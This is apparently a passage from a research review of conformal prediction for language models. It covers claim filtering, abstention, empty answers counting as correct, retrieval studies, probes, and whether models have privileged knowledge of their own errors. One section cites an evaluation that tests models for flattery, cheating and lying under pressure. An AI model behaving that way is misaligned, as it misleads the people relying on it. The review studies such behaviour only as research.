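Suppose two of nine calibration answers contain no false claims, and the highest-scoring false claims in the other seven score 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. The threshold is 0.70 (rank 8) for α = 0.2 and 0.90 (rank 9) for α = 0.1. The table shows both thresholds applied to an invented answer about Marie Curie.

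| Claim | Score | Kept at α = 0.2 | Kept at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| She won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| She discovered polonium | 0.85 | Yes | No |
| She died in 1934 | 0.75 | Yes | No |
| She taught at a women's college in Sèvres | 0.60 | No | No |
| She had three children (false) | 0.40 | No | No |

The filter removes the false claim along with one true claim at α = 0.2 and three at α = 0.1. At α = 0.05, nine calibration answers are too few, so the procedure has to delete the whole answer.

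Mohri and Hashimoto connect the number of claims kept to the size of an ordinary prediction set by treating an answer as the set of all statements that imply it. Deleting a claim makes the answer less specific, so more statements imply it and the set grows. An answer with few claims left therefore corresponds to a large prediction set, and an empty answer to a set that contains every option.

### What GPT-4 kept in 2024

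Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets: FActScore (biographies), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and MATH (mathematics problems). They marked the claims themselves because they found extensive errors in earlier marking by crowd workers.

Mohri and Hashimoto compared five ways of scoring claims. The first was random, the second favoured claims that came earlier in the answer, and the third used the confidence GPT-4 stated when asked about the claim. The fourth, frequency, counted how many of five newly sampled answers contained the claim and used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties. The fifth was an oracle score based on whether each claim was actually true, so only false claims had to be removed. They report that both GPT-4 scores gave a reasonable trade-off between correctness and claims lost, and that frequency looked especially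 promising.

The number of claims a random score could keep is a useful baseline for judging a result. Suppose a share e of the unfiltered answers contain a false claim, and filtering lowers this share to α. A random score keeps every claim with the same probability p. An answer with one false claim then remains false with probability p, and an answer with several remains false with a higher probability. The share of false answers after filtering is therefore at least e × p, so p is at most α/e.

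The next table compares this limit with the approximate results for frequency scoring.

| Dataset | Fully correct before filtering | Fully correct after filtering | Claims kept | Most a random score could keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25% | 80% | 50% | 27% |
| Natural Questions | 75% | 90% | 75% | 40% |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | 90% | 40% |

The frequency score kept about twice as many claims as a random score could have, which is good evidence that it tracked GPT-4's errors. The advantage on biographies was probably larger than the table shows. If each faulty biography had three false claims, a random score could keep only about 10% of the claims.

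The number of claims kept is hard to interpret without the error rate before filtering. FActScore has the lowest retention in the table, mainly because three quarters of the original biographies contained an error. If e is no higher than α, the filter doesn't need to remove anything, so a model can keep all its claims even if it has no self-knowledge. Set size is confounded with accuracy in the same way.

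### Declining to answer

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, let the model withhold a whole answer. The system answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and the method picks the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers given on the calibration questions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of wrong answers, so of the thresholds that satisfy the condition, the lowest has the lowest abstention rate. With that threshold, the expected share of new questions that get a wrong answer is at most α.

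With ten calibration questions and α = 0.05, even a record without errors gives 1/11, or about 9%, which is above the 5% limit, so the system has to decline every question. It did so in the experiments with 10 and 15 calibration questions. With 20, the condition could be met, and the average abstention rate fell to between 36% and 89%, depending on the score.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compared three measures of confidence using Google's Gemini Pro. For the match count, they sampled ten extra answers and had the model judge how many agreed with its main answer. For the expected match count, they asked the model for the number of agreeing answers in a single prompt and averaged the possible numbers, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them. The log-probability score is the logarithm of the probability of the main answer's text. They tested the three measures on TriviaQA and on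 Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have gone somewhere.

The table shows results with the largest calibration sets (3,200 and 800 questions). The last column is the error rate divided by the share of questions answered. Without abstention, the error rates were about 12% on Temporal Sequences and 20% on TriviaQA, judging from runs in which the model answered almost every question.

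| Dataset and score | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Abstention rate | Wrong answers, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences (α = 0.05), expected match count | 3.5% | 33% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences (α = 0.05), match count | 1.5% | 41% | 3% |
| Temporal Sequences (α = 0.05), log-probability | 3.8% | 61% | 10% |
| TriviaQA (α = 0.1), expected match count | 7.1% | 65% | 20% |
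| TriviaQA (α = 0.1), match count | 0% | 100% | none given |
| TriviaQA (α = 0.1), log-probability | 6.2% | 54% | 14% |

Declining questions at random would leave the last column at the original error rate. On Temporal Sequences, log-probability did little better than random, while both match counts removed most of the errors. The expected match count was still far from perfect, because abstaining only on questions the model answered wrongly could have achieved the same error rate by declining about 9% of the questions.

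On TriviaQA, the expected match count met its target without making the given answers more reliable than the original ones. At α = 0.2, it had declined about 12% of questions and lowered the error rate among the answers given to 16%. Disagreement between samples therefore exposed some errors, but the score could not rank the remaining answers well enough to find more. With the plain match count, the system declined every question. Evidently, Gemini gave the same wrong answer in all ten samples on at least about 10% of questions, so requiring all ten to agree was not strict enough.

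The error rates on Temporal Sequences are less certain than they look in the table. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues marked the answers automatically and found four marking mistakes in a sample of 100, which is a lot compared with error rates of 2% to 4%.

### Empty answers count as correct

Abstention and claim filtering have the same loophole. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as correct, and a system can meet any target by saying nothing. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, write this as an identity:

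share counted as correct = share empty + share non-empty × share correct among the non-empty.

Suppose the target is for 95% of filtered answers to contain no false claims. Of 100 answers, 80 are empty, 15 contain only true claims and 5 contain a false one. The system meets its target, but a quarter of the answers that a user can read are wrong. If only 5 of the 100 answers were non-empty, all 5 could be wrong and the system would still meet its target.

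*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of what remains after a filter removes claims from an answer. The non-empty rate is the share of answers with at least one claim left. Non-vacuous empirical factuality is the share of these answers in which every claim is true. Because an answer can be true and still useless, the paper also measures sufficient correctness, which is whether the remaining text contains enough to answer the question. The conditional version of this measure includes only questions for which the unfiltered answer was sufficient, which separates the damage done by the filter from gaps in the original answer.

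Chen and colleagues studied answers written with retrieved documents (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). They supplied a suitable reference text for every question, so retrieval failures could not affect the results. At high targets, the filters kept few of the true claims whichever score they used, and often removed every claim.

Chen and colleagues also compared language models' confidence in a claim with the output of small entailment models, which are trained to classify whether one text supports another. On FActScore, a document-level entailment model with 184 million parameters matched or beat language models with billions. They report that the entailment model needs less than a hundredth of the computation, but their own estimates for the same amount of text put it at about a thirtieth of what gpt-oss-20b, one of the language models, needs. The result only partly held in mathematics,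 where filtering by language-model confidence kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty.

Larger scoring models weren't reliably better. Results on FActScore improved with size in the Llama 3 family, got worse in the Qwen3 family and showed no pattern in SmolLM2. GPT-5-nano wrote the answers in these comparisons, so the results concern how well one model checks another's claims.

Another of their experiments shows how factuality can meet its target even when the scores work poorly. They replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and factuality fell well below target. When they put the same share of false claims into the calibration answers, factuality returned to target, but the non-empty rate dropped sharply. The scores were no better at separating false claims from true ones than before, and recalibration had made up for this by deleting more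 claims.

### Shorter answers or fewer answers

The number of claims kept also depends on how the method removes errors. When Mohri and Hashimoto filtered biographies at α = 0.2, most biographies lost about half of their claims, and few kept all or none. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves each answer intact and chooses between answers. The method samples 20 answers to a question, multiplies the scores of the claims in each, and draws from the answers whose product reaches a calibrated threshold. The draw always includes an option to abstain, which has a weight of 10% before the threshold removes any answers.

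They compared this with claim filtering, using the same language model (Llama-3.3-70B), the same source of claim scores (GPT-4o) and the same guarantee. At intermediate targets, both methods produced about the same number of claims per question. But filtering removed claims evenly across questions, while the new method mostly abstained on hard questions and gave full-length answers to easier ones. The new method's non-empty biographies were slightly more likely to contain an error.

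The more useful pattern depends on the task. When abstentions were included in the average, a language model acting as judge preferred the filtered biographies. On mathematics problems, filtering often broke the solution, and at targets of about 60% and above it left a large share of solutions incomplete. Both methods used the same model and claim scores, so none of these differences is evidence about self-knowledge.

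For reasoning tasks, the number of claims kept also depends on what counts as correct. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, point out that filtering claims one by one can delete a step that a later step relies on. They therefore require each remaining step to follow from the ones before it. They use GPT-4o to graph which steps depend on which, and filter groups of connected steps together. Under this stricter definition, they kept at least 80% of the claims at 90% factuality. This figure is not directly comparable with the 90% that Mohri and Hashimoto kept on MATH, because the two methods use different definitions of correctness.

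### Strict targets in retrieval systems

Two recent studies show how large the drawbacks of a strict target can be. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, September 2026) tests systems that search for documents up to three times, rewriting the query after each search. In the second study, published in October, the model decides whether to search again.

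Both studies use 60 questions from each of three datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA's questions require facts from several documents. In each of 100 random splits, half of the questions calibrate the filter and the other half test it. A claim scores highly if it resembles a relevant retrieved passage. The September study measures a passage's relevance by its similarity to the original question, and the October study by its similarity to the query that first retrieved it. The language model that wrote the answers also labelled each claim as supported or not.

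In the September study, between 55.6% and 76.0% of unfiltered answers were fully supported. Filtering at a 95% target raised this to between 95.8% and 97.2%, but left only 9.7% to 51.4% of answers non-empty. The narrow range of support after filtering is not evidence about the models, because with 30 calibration questions the threshold's rank is ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, and by the rank argument the expected rate is 30/31, or 96.8%, for any score.

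The most extreme case was GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. Raising the target from 85% to 95% reduced the share of non-empty answers from 46.4% to 9.7%, while the proportion of those answers that were fully supported fell slightly, from 74.3% to 71.7%. The claims with the highest scores were evidently no more reliable than those just below them.

Even 71.7% is an overestimate, because it averages the rates from the 100 splits. Splits with a very high threshold leave few non-empty answers, nearly all of them supported, but count as much as splits that leave many. Across all splits combined, 9.7% of answers were non-empty and 3.57% contained an unsupported claim, so only about 63% of the non-empty answers were fully supported.

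The October study includes a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. On Natural Questions, filtering at the 95% target raised the share of its non-empty answers that were fully supported from 65.33% to 89.14%, but left only 17.23% of answers non-empty. The last column of the table estimates the rate for all splits together, using the error rate that the rank argument predicts at each target.

| Target | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Fully supported among non-empty, average of splits | Fully supported among non-empty, all splits together (estimate) |
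|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65.3% | 65% |
| 80% | 79.3% | 63.0% | 78.1% | 76% |
| 85% | 63.0% | 46.6% | 82.2% | 80% |
| 90% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 84.5% | 81% |
| 92.5% | 35.8% | 23.7% | 86.2% | 82% |
| 95% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% | 81% |

By this estimate, filtering made the answers more reliable, but nearly all of the improvement had occurred by the 90% target. Raising the target from 90% to 95% removed two thirds of the remaining answers without making the rest more reliable. The estimates are rough because they rest on only 60 questions.

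The small calibration set makes the strictest target especially fragile. That target uses rank 30 of 30, the highest threshold in the set, so the single worst answer determines how much the filter deletes from every other answer. One unsupported claim that closely resembles a passage, or one true claim that the model mislabels, could make the filter delete most of the output. With a larger calibration set, the threshold would depend less on any one answer. With 1,000 questions, the 95% target would use the 50th-highest threshold.

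### Retention compared with the original error rate

These retention figures are easier to compare alongside the limit for a random score. At the 95% target, the expected share of answers with an unsupported claim is 1/31, so a random score could keep at most 1/31 divided by the share of unfiltered answers that contain such a claim. The table gives this limit for both models in the October study.

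| Model and dataset | Fully supported before filtering | Claims kept at the 95% target | Most a random score could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 81.4% | 23.6% | 17.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 65.3% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 85.3% | 43.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 70.9% | 27.1% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 64.8% | 11.8% | 9.2% |
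| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 66.8% | 39.1% | 9.7% |

On Natural Questions, the filter kept hardly more claims than a random score could have, for either model. On TriviaQA, the scores probably separated supported claims from unsupported ones better for Llama than for GPT-6 Luna. The filter kept four times as many of Llama's claims as a random score could have, and only twice as many of GPT-6 Luna's. It kept slightly more claims for GPT-6 Luna than for Llama, but Llama's original answers contained an unsupported claim more than twice as often.

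A looser target can completely hide how good the score is. At the 80% target on TriviaQA, GPT-6 Luna kept 98.2% of its claims because 85.3% of its answers already met the condition without filtering.

Keeping a high share of claims can be evidence of self-knowledge only if the share is well above what a random score could achieve from the same starting error rate. Frequency scoring met this condition for GPT-4 in 2024, using scores based on the model's own samples and stated confidence. Llama's result on TriviaQA also meets it, but the result provides little evidence about Llama's knowledge of its own reliability, because the scores measure similarity between texts and Llama labelled its own claims.

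## Whose knowledge the score carries

A conformal procedure accepts scores from any source, so prediction sets can be small because of information the language model doesn't have. Small sets are evidence of the model's self-knowledge only if the information in the score comes from the model.

| Source of the score | What small sets show | Whom the evidence is about |
|---|---|---|
| The model's option probabilities | The numbers that produce the model's answers also separate right options from wrong ones | The model |
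| Agreement among the model's sampled answers | Much the same, estimated from frequencies | The model, and any second model that groups the answers by meaning |
| The confidence the model states | The model's reports about its answers are informative | The model, including what it can report |
| A probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity) | Someone with marked answers can extract useful information from that activity | The model and the probe's training data |
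| A score fitted to shrink the sets | The score's inputs and training data are informative together | Whatever supplied the inputs and training data |
| Another model or a reference text | Outside evidence separates right answers from wrong ones | The other model or the text |

The entailment models that check claims against a text belong in the last row. Other scores combine several sources. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, found that a model judged one of its answers more accurately after seeing many of its other samples. That score combines agreement between samples with the model's stated judgement.

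### A score trained to make sets small

In *Monty Hall and Optimized Conformal Prediction to Improve Decision-Making with LLMs*, Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to produce scores that minimise set size. The network takes as input the language model's option logits and its next-to-last layer's activations at the end of the prompt. They left the language model unchanged.

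Set size is hard to minimise directly because it jumps whenever an option crosses the threshold. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore count each option as

1 / (1 + exp(−β(g − τ))),

where g is the option's score (higher is better here), τ is the threshold and β sets how steep the curve is. The value is close to 1 for options well above the threshold and close to 0 for options well below it, so the sum over all options is a smooth version of set size. Training minimises the average of this sum plus a penalty for missing the coverage target. Two further terms reward high scores for right answers and keep the network's weights small. The researchers then recalculate the threshold on separate calibration questions, which preserves the coverage guarantee.

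They tested three small models on three datasets with 4, 10 or 15 options per question, which made 27 combinations. With a 95% coverage target, the trained score gave significantly smaller sets than the option probabilities in 17 combinations, at similar coverage. In six others the sets shrank but coverage also fell significantly, and in the other four the differences were not significant.

| Model and questions | Size with option probabilities | Size with trained score | Coverage |
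|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, TruthfulQA, 10 options | 7.52 | 5.64 | 95.4% → 97.2% |
| Gemma-2, choosing a software tool, 15 options | 3.54 | 1.77 | 96.1% → 95.2% |
| Llama-3, MMLU, 4 options | 2.56 | 2.53 | 95.8% → 95.6% |
| Llama-3, TruthfulQA, 15 options | 10.61 | 10.62 | 94.7% → 94.7% |

On the ten-option TruthfulQA questions, Gemma-2 had the largest prediction sets of the three models when the score used option probabilities, and the smallest when it was the trained score. A large set under one score therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information needed for a smaller set.

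The smaller sets are weaker evidence about what Gemma-2 knows. The network learned from questions with marked answers, so it could have learned which option letters Gemma-2 chooses too often, which topics it gets wrong, or even some facts about the subject. Vishwakarma and colleagues note that a different language model could supply the score, in which case the extra information would come entirely from outside Gemma-2.

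### Scores from internal layers

In work from April 2026, Wang and colleagues scored a language model's answers using all of its layers. They sampled between 10 and 50 answers to each question and passed each layer's activity through the model's output layer to get the probabilities the model would assign if it stopped at that layer. For each layer, they measured how much seeing the question raised the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The sum over layers is the answer's layer score.

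They rescaled the layer scores for each question so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. An answer's final score is the average of its rescaled layer score and its frequency among the samples.

They compared this score with SConU-Pro, a version of SConU. When calibration and test questions came from different subjects in MMLU-Pro, using this score instead of SConU-Pro reduced the average set size over five models from 2.17 to 1.80 answers. The share of sets that missed the right answer also fell, from 14.4% to 11.9%, so lower coverage can't explain the smaller sets. On medical questions without a change of subject, the reduction was much smaller, from 1.70 to 1.63 answers for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 1.64 to 1.58 for Llama-3.1-8B.

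The rescaling limits what these results show about self-knowledge. It keeps the order of answers to the same question but removes most of the differences between questions, and self-knowledge depends on those differences. The internal signal therefore seems to help mainly in choosing among candidate answers.

On multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single letter, the formula can also give a lower score to an answer the model always chooses than to one it chooses half the time. If every sample is the same letter, the highest and lowest layer scores are equal, so the rescaled score is 0 and the letter's final score is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. If the samples split evenly between two letters, the one with the higher layer score gets (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The software may avoid this by handling unanimous answers separately.

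Another method from April 2026 compares a new text with labelled examples. Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, used BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, both fine-tuned to classify text. For each candidate label, they divided the text's average distance to the nearest examples with that label by its average distance to the nearest examples with other labels, measuring distances between activity in one chosen layer. Early and middle layers often worked better than the last one.

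This method also raised accuracy by up to 4.09 percentage points on the smallest model. Besides estimating the reliability of the model's answers, it replaces some of them with better ones. Its small sets show what the layer and the labelled examples can achieve together, which may be more than the model achieves alone.

### Information a model contains and information it uses

*Inside-Out* (2025) reports direct evidence that models contain information their outputs don't reveal. It compares how well different scores rank right answers above wrong ones. In all 12 combinations of three models and four types of fact, a probe of the model's internal activity did better than every score computed from its outputs. The average advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Two models with equally large sets under an output-based score may therefore differ greatly in how much usable information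 they contain.

Whether this information counts as the model's knowledge is partly a philosophical question. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes three relations between a system and information about its own reasoning:

- The system *contains* information that someone could in principle recover by examining its internal states.
- The system *uses* information that affects which conclusions it reaches and keeps.
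- Information is *available to self-assessment* if it affects the system's judgements about whether its conclusions are justified.

A successful probe shows only that a model contains the information. Option probabilities are evidence that the model uses the information, because they determine which answer it gives. Only a judgement the model makes about its own answers, such as stated confidence, can show that the information is available to it when it assesses itself.

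### Can another model predict the errors equally well?

Even a signal taken from inside a model may contain little information specific to that model. The model's activity on a question about an obscure treaty may reflect only that the treaty is obscure, which would make the question hard for any model. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own states that others don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can feel without observing their own behaviour.

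A model can report correctly on itself without privileged access to its own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan in which a language model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own sampling temperature. But a different model could infer the temperature equally well from the same prompt and text. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was.

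The usual test for privileged access compares a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it, after both have learned from the same data. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect each model's behaviour. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own, so the study found no evidence of privileged access.

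Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, applied this kind of test directly to errors. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity while reading the question or another model's. The main experiments covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

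Over all questions, a model's own activity did not reliably predict its success better than another model's activity did. But models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so signs that one will succeed also help to predict the other's success. The two models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, the same kind of comparison that Kadavath and colleagues had used for P(IK).

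On these questions, a model's own activity predicted its factual errors better than other models' activity did. In a version of the test that added the larger Qwen-3-32B, the AUROC advantage over the best other model on TriviaQA was between 0.015 and 0.034, averaged over layers. The advantage was absent in early layers and grew in later ones, which would fit a signal that depends on whether the model recalls a fact. In mathematics there was no advantage, and other models' activity often gave better predictions.

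The gap on factual questions probably overstates how much a model's own activity adds. A probe of another model picks up signs that the other model will succeed, and these signs are misleading on questions that only one of the two models gets right. But they can mislead only if they are specific to the other model, so the result suggests that models contain some private information about their own success.

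Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, reached a more negative conclusion by fine-tuning whole models to predict errors. When the models were given the answers, Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen had learned more of the right answers. When they were given only the questions, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

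However, Llama answers 78.3% of these exam questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate as either model. The two predictors' equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that they identify errors equally well.

Xiao and colleagues also trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on records of right and wrong answers from eight models. When it judged Llama3-70B's answers, its AUROC was 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). The comparison favours Qwen3-8B because Llama had no training for the task. But Qwen3-8B did slightly better when trained on all eight models' records than on its own alone (0.867 against 0.835).

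A system that used Qwen3-8B's judgements to decide when Llama should abstain would abstain on fewer questions at the same error rate. This would show that Qwen3-8B can recognise Llama's errors, but it would give almost no evidence of whether Llama can recognise them itself.

### What models report about language and behaviour

Two studies of models' self-reports are often relevant to this debate, but neither directly tests whether a model can identify its wrong answers.

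Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. They took pairs of sentences, such as a grammatical sentence and a faulty variant, and compared the probabilities a model gave to the two with its reply when asked which was better. They did the same for pairs of words that could continue a text.

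If models could report their own probabilities, a model's replies should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. The researchers compared near-identical models, including copies that differed only in the random numbers used to start training, and found no such advantage. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even though using either one to choose between sentences usually picked the correct sentence.

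This result is a reason not to assume that a model's stated confidence reports its option probabilities. Prediction sets built from one could be much larger than sets built from the other. But Song and colleagues measured whether replies matched probabilities, and a reply that doesn't match them can still indicate whether an answer is right. They also didn't train the models to report their probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues that did involve training. In that experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same behaviour did. Song and colleagues object that the experiment didn't control for how similar the two models were.

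In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar asked models how they would behave in nine evaluations, including tests of flattery, cheating and lying under pressure. For each evaluation, they measured how often a model showed the tested behavior under different conditions, and correlated these rates with the model's predictions. The evaluation closest to error prediction is Capability, which concerns how well models do in different exam subjects.

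| Source of the prediction | Average over evaluations | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model about itself, given a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model about AI agents in general, given a description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model about itself, given the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
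| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Models' self-descriptions were largely generic. Asking about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking a model about itself, and other models' self-descriptions fit a model better than its own did. Larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the data could not rule out a small improvement.

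The Capability results are weaker evidence against self-knowledge in error prediction than they seem. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in Capability is specific to a model, because the same subjects are hard for different models. Each model therefore had almost nothing to report that was specific to it. The evaluation also concerns success rates across many questions, whereas a prediction set depends on the model's signals about a single question.

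Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved greatly on a measure of how readily they agree. For Llama-3.3-70B, for example, the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But the training also changed the behaviour, so the researchers had to measure it again. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other evaluations, and there was no consistent gain on Capability.

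Another kind of fine-tuning trains models on a task closer to predicting single errors. The researchers used 30,000 examples to train models to predict a feature of their next reply, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new types of feature rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, compared with 43.2% for always guessing the most common answer. Llama's predictions about its general behaviour hardly changed. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that the activity producing a reply already contains the reply's features, so training only has to connect that activity to a report. This explanation would not apply to a model's success rate across a whole subject, which no single reply contains.

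If this is right, training a model to report doubts about a single answer should be easier than training it to describe its weaknesses in general. Researchers would still need a comparison with other models to show that the reports depend on privileged access.

### Two meanings of self-knowledge

Researchers who accept any usable internal signal as self-knowledge can point out that someone outside the model has to read its option probabilities too, because the model doesn't report them. Rejecting probes for that reason would also rule out most of the evidence from prediction sets. Developers can also build a probe into a system that declines doubtful questions, which helps users whether or not the model could have reported the doubt itself.

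A lack of privileged access isn't a decisive objection to this view either. A chess player who learns from lost games that they are weak in endgames has self-knowledge, even if a coach who watched the same games knows it equally well. Similarly, a model's confidence can track its errors even if another model could predict them just as accurately.

On a narrower view, a model's self-knowledge includes only what it can report or act on, because a model can contain information that it can't use. A probe may find a sign of error that has no effect on what the model says or does, just as a thermometer can show a fever that the patient hasn't noticed. A model working alone can ask for help, check a calculation or decline to answer only if something that affects its output signals the need.

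What an agent reports about its conclusions can also differ from how it acts on them. Agolli describes an agent that correctly finds a security flaw in some software, then accepts a misleading warning that its reasoning was probably faulty. If the process that keeps or drops conclusions responds to signs of sound reasoning that the agent can't access when assessing itself, the agent may rightly keep its conclusion while judging it unjustified, and its stated confidence would understate the information it acts on.

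Vishwakarma and colleagues asked each question again with only the options in the prediction set. Gemma-2's accuracy on the ten-option TruthfulQA questions rose from 56.5% to 60.8% when the sets came from the trained score, but hardly changed when they came from the model's option probabilities. Some of the useful information may already have been in Gemma-2's activity, but the model benefited from it only after an outside procedure had removed wrong options from the prompt.

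To test whether a model uses an internal signal, researchers must change the signal and observe the effect. If weakening an error signal makes the model more confident in its wrong answers, the signal affects its judgement. Ashuach and colleagues propose such an experiment because their probes show only correlations.

Whether a model can detect changes to its own activity is a separate question. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Lindsey added a concept to models' internal activity and the models sometimes named it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably distinguish such changes from changes to the input text. The models may therefore detect that something is unusual without recognising that it is internal.

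Prediction sets could provide a simpler comparison. Suppose that, at the same coverage, a model's sets average 2.4 options when built from its option probabilities, 1.8 when built from a probe of its internal activity, and 1.9 when built from an identical probe of another model's activity. The probe of the model's own activity reduces the average by 0.6 options, but the probe of the other model's activity reduces it by 0.5. Only the remaining 0.1 is evidence of information that an outside model lacks.
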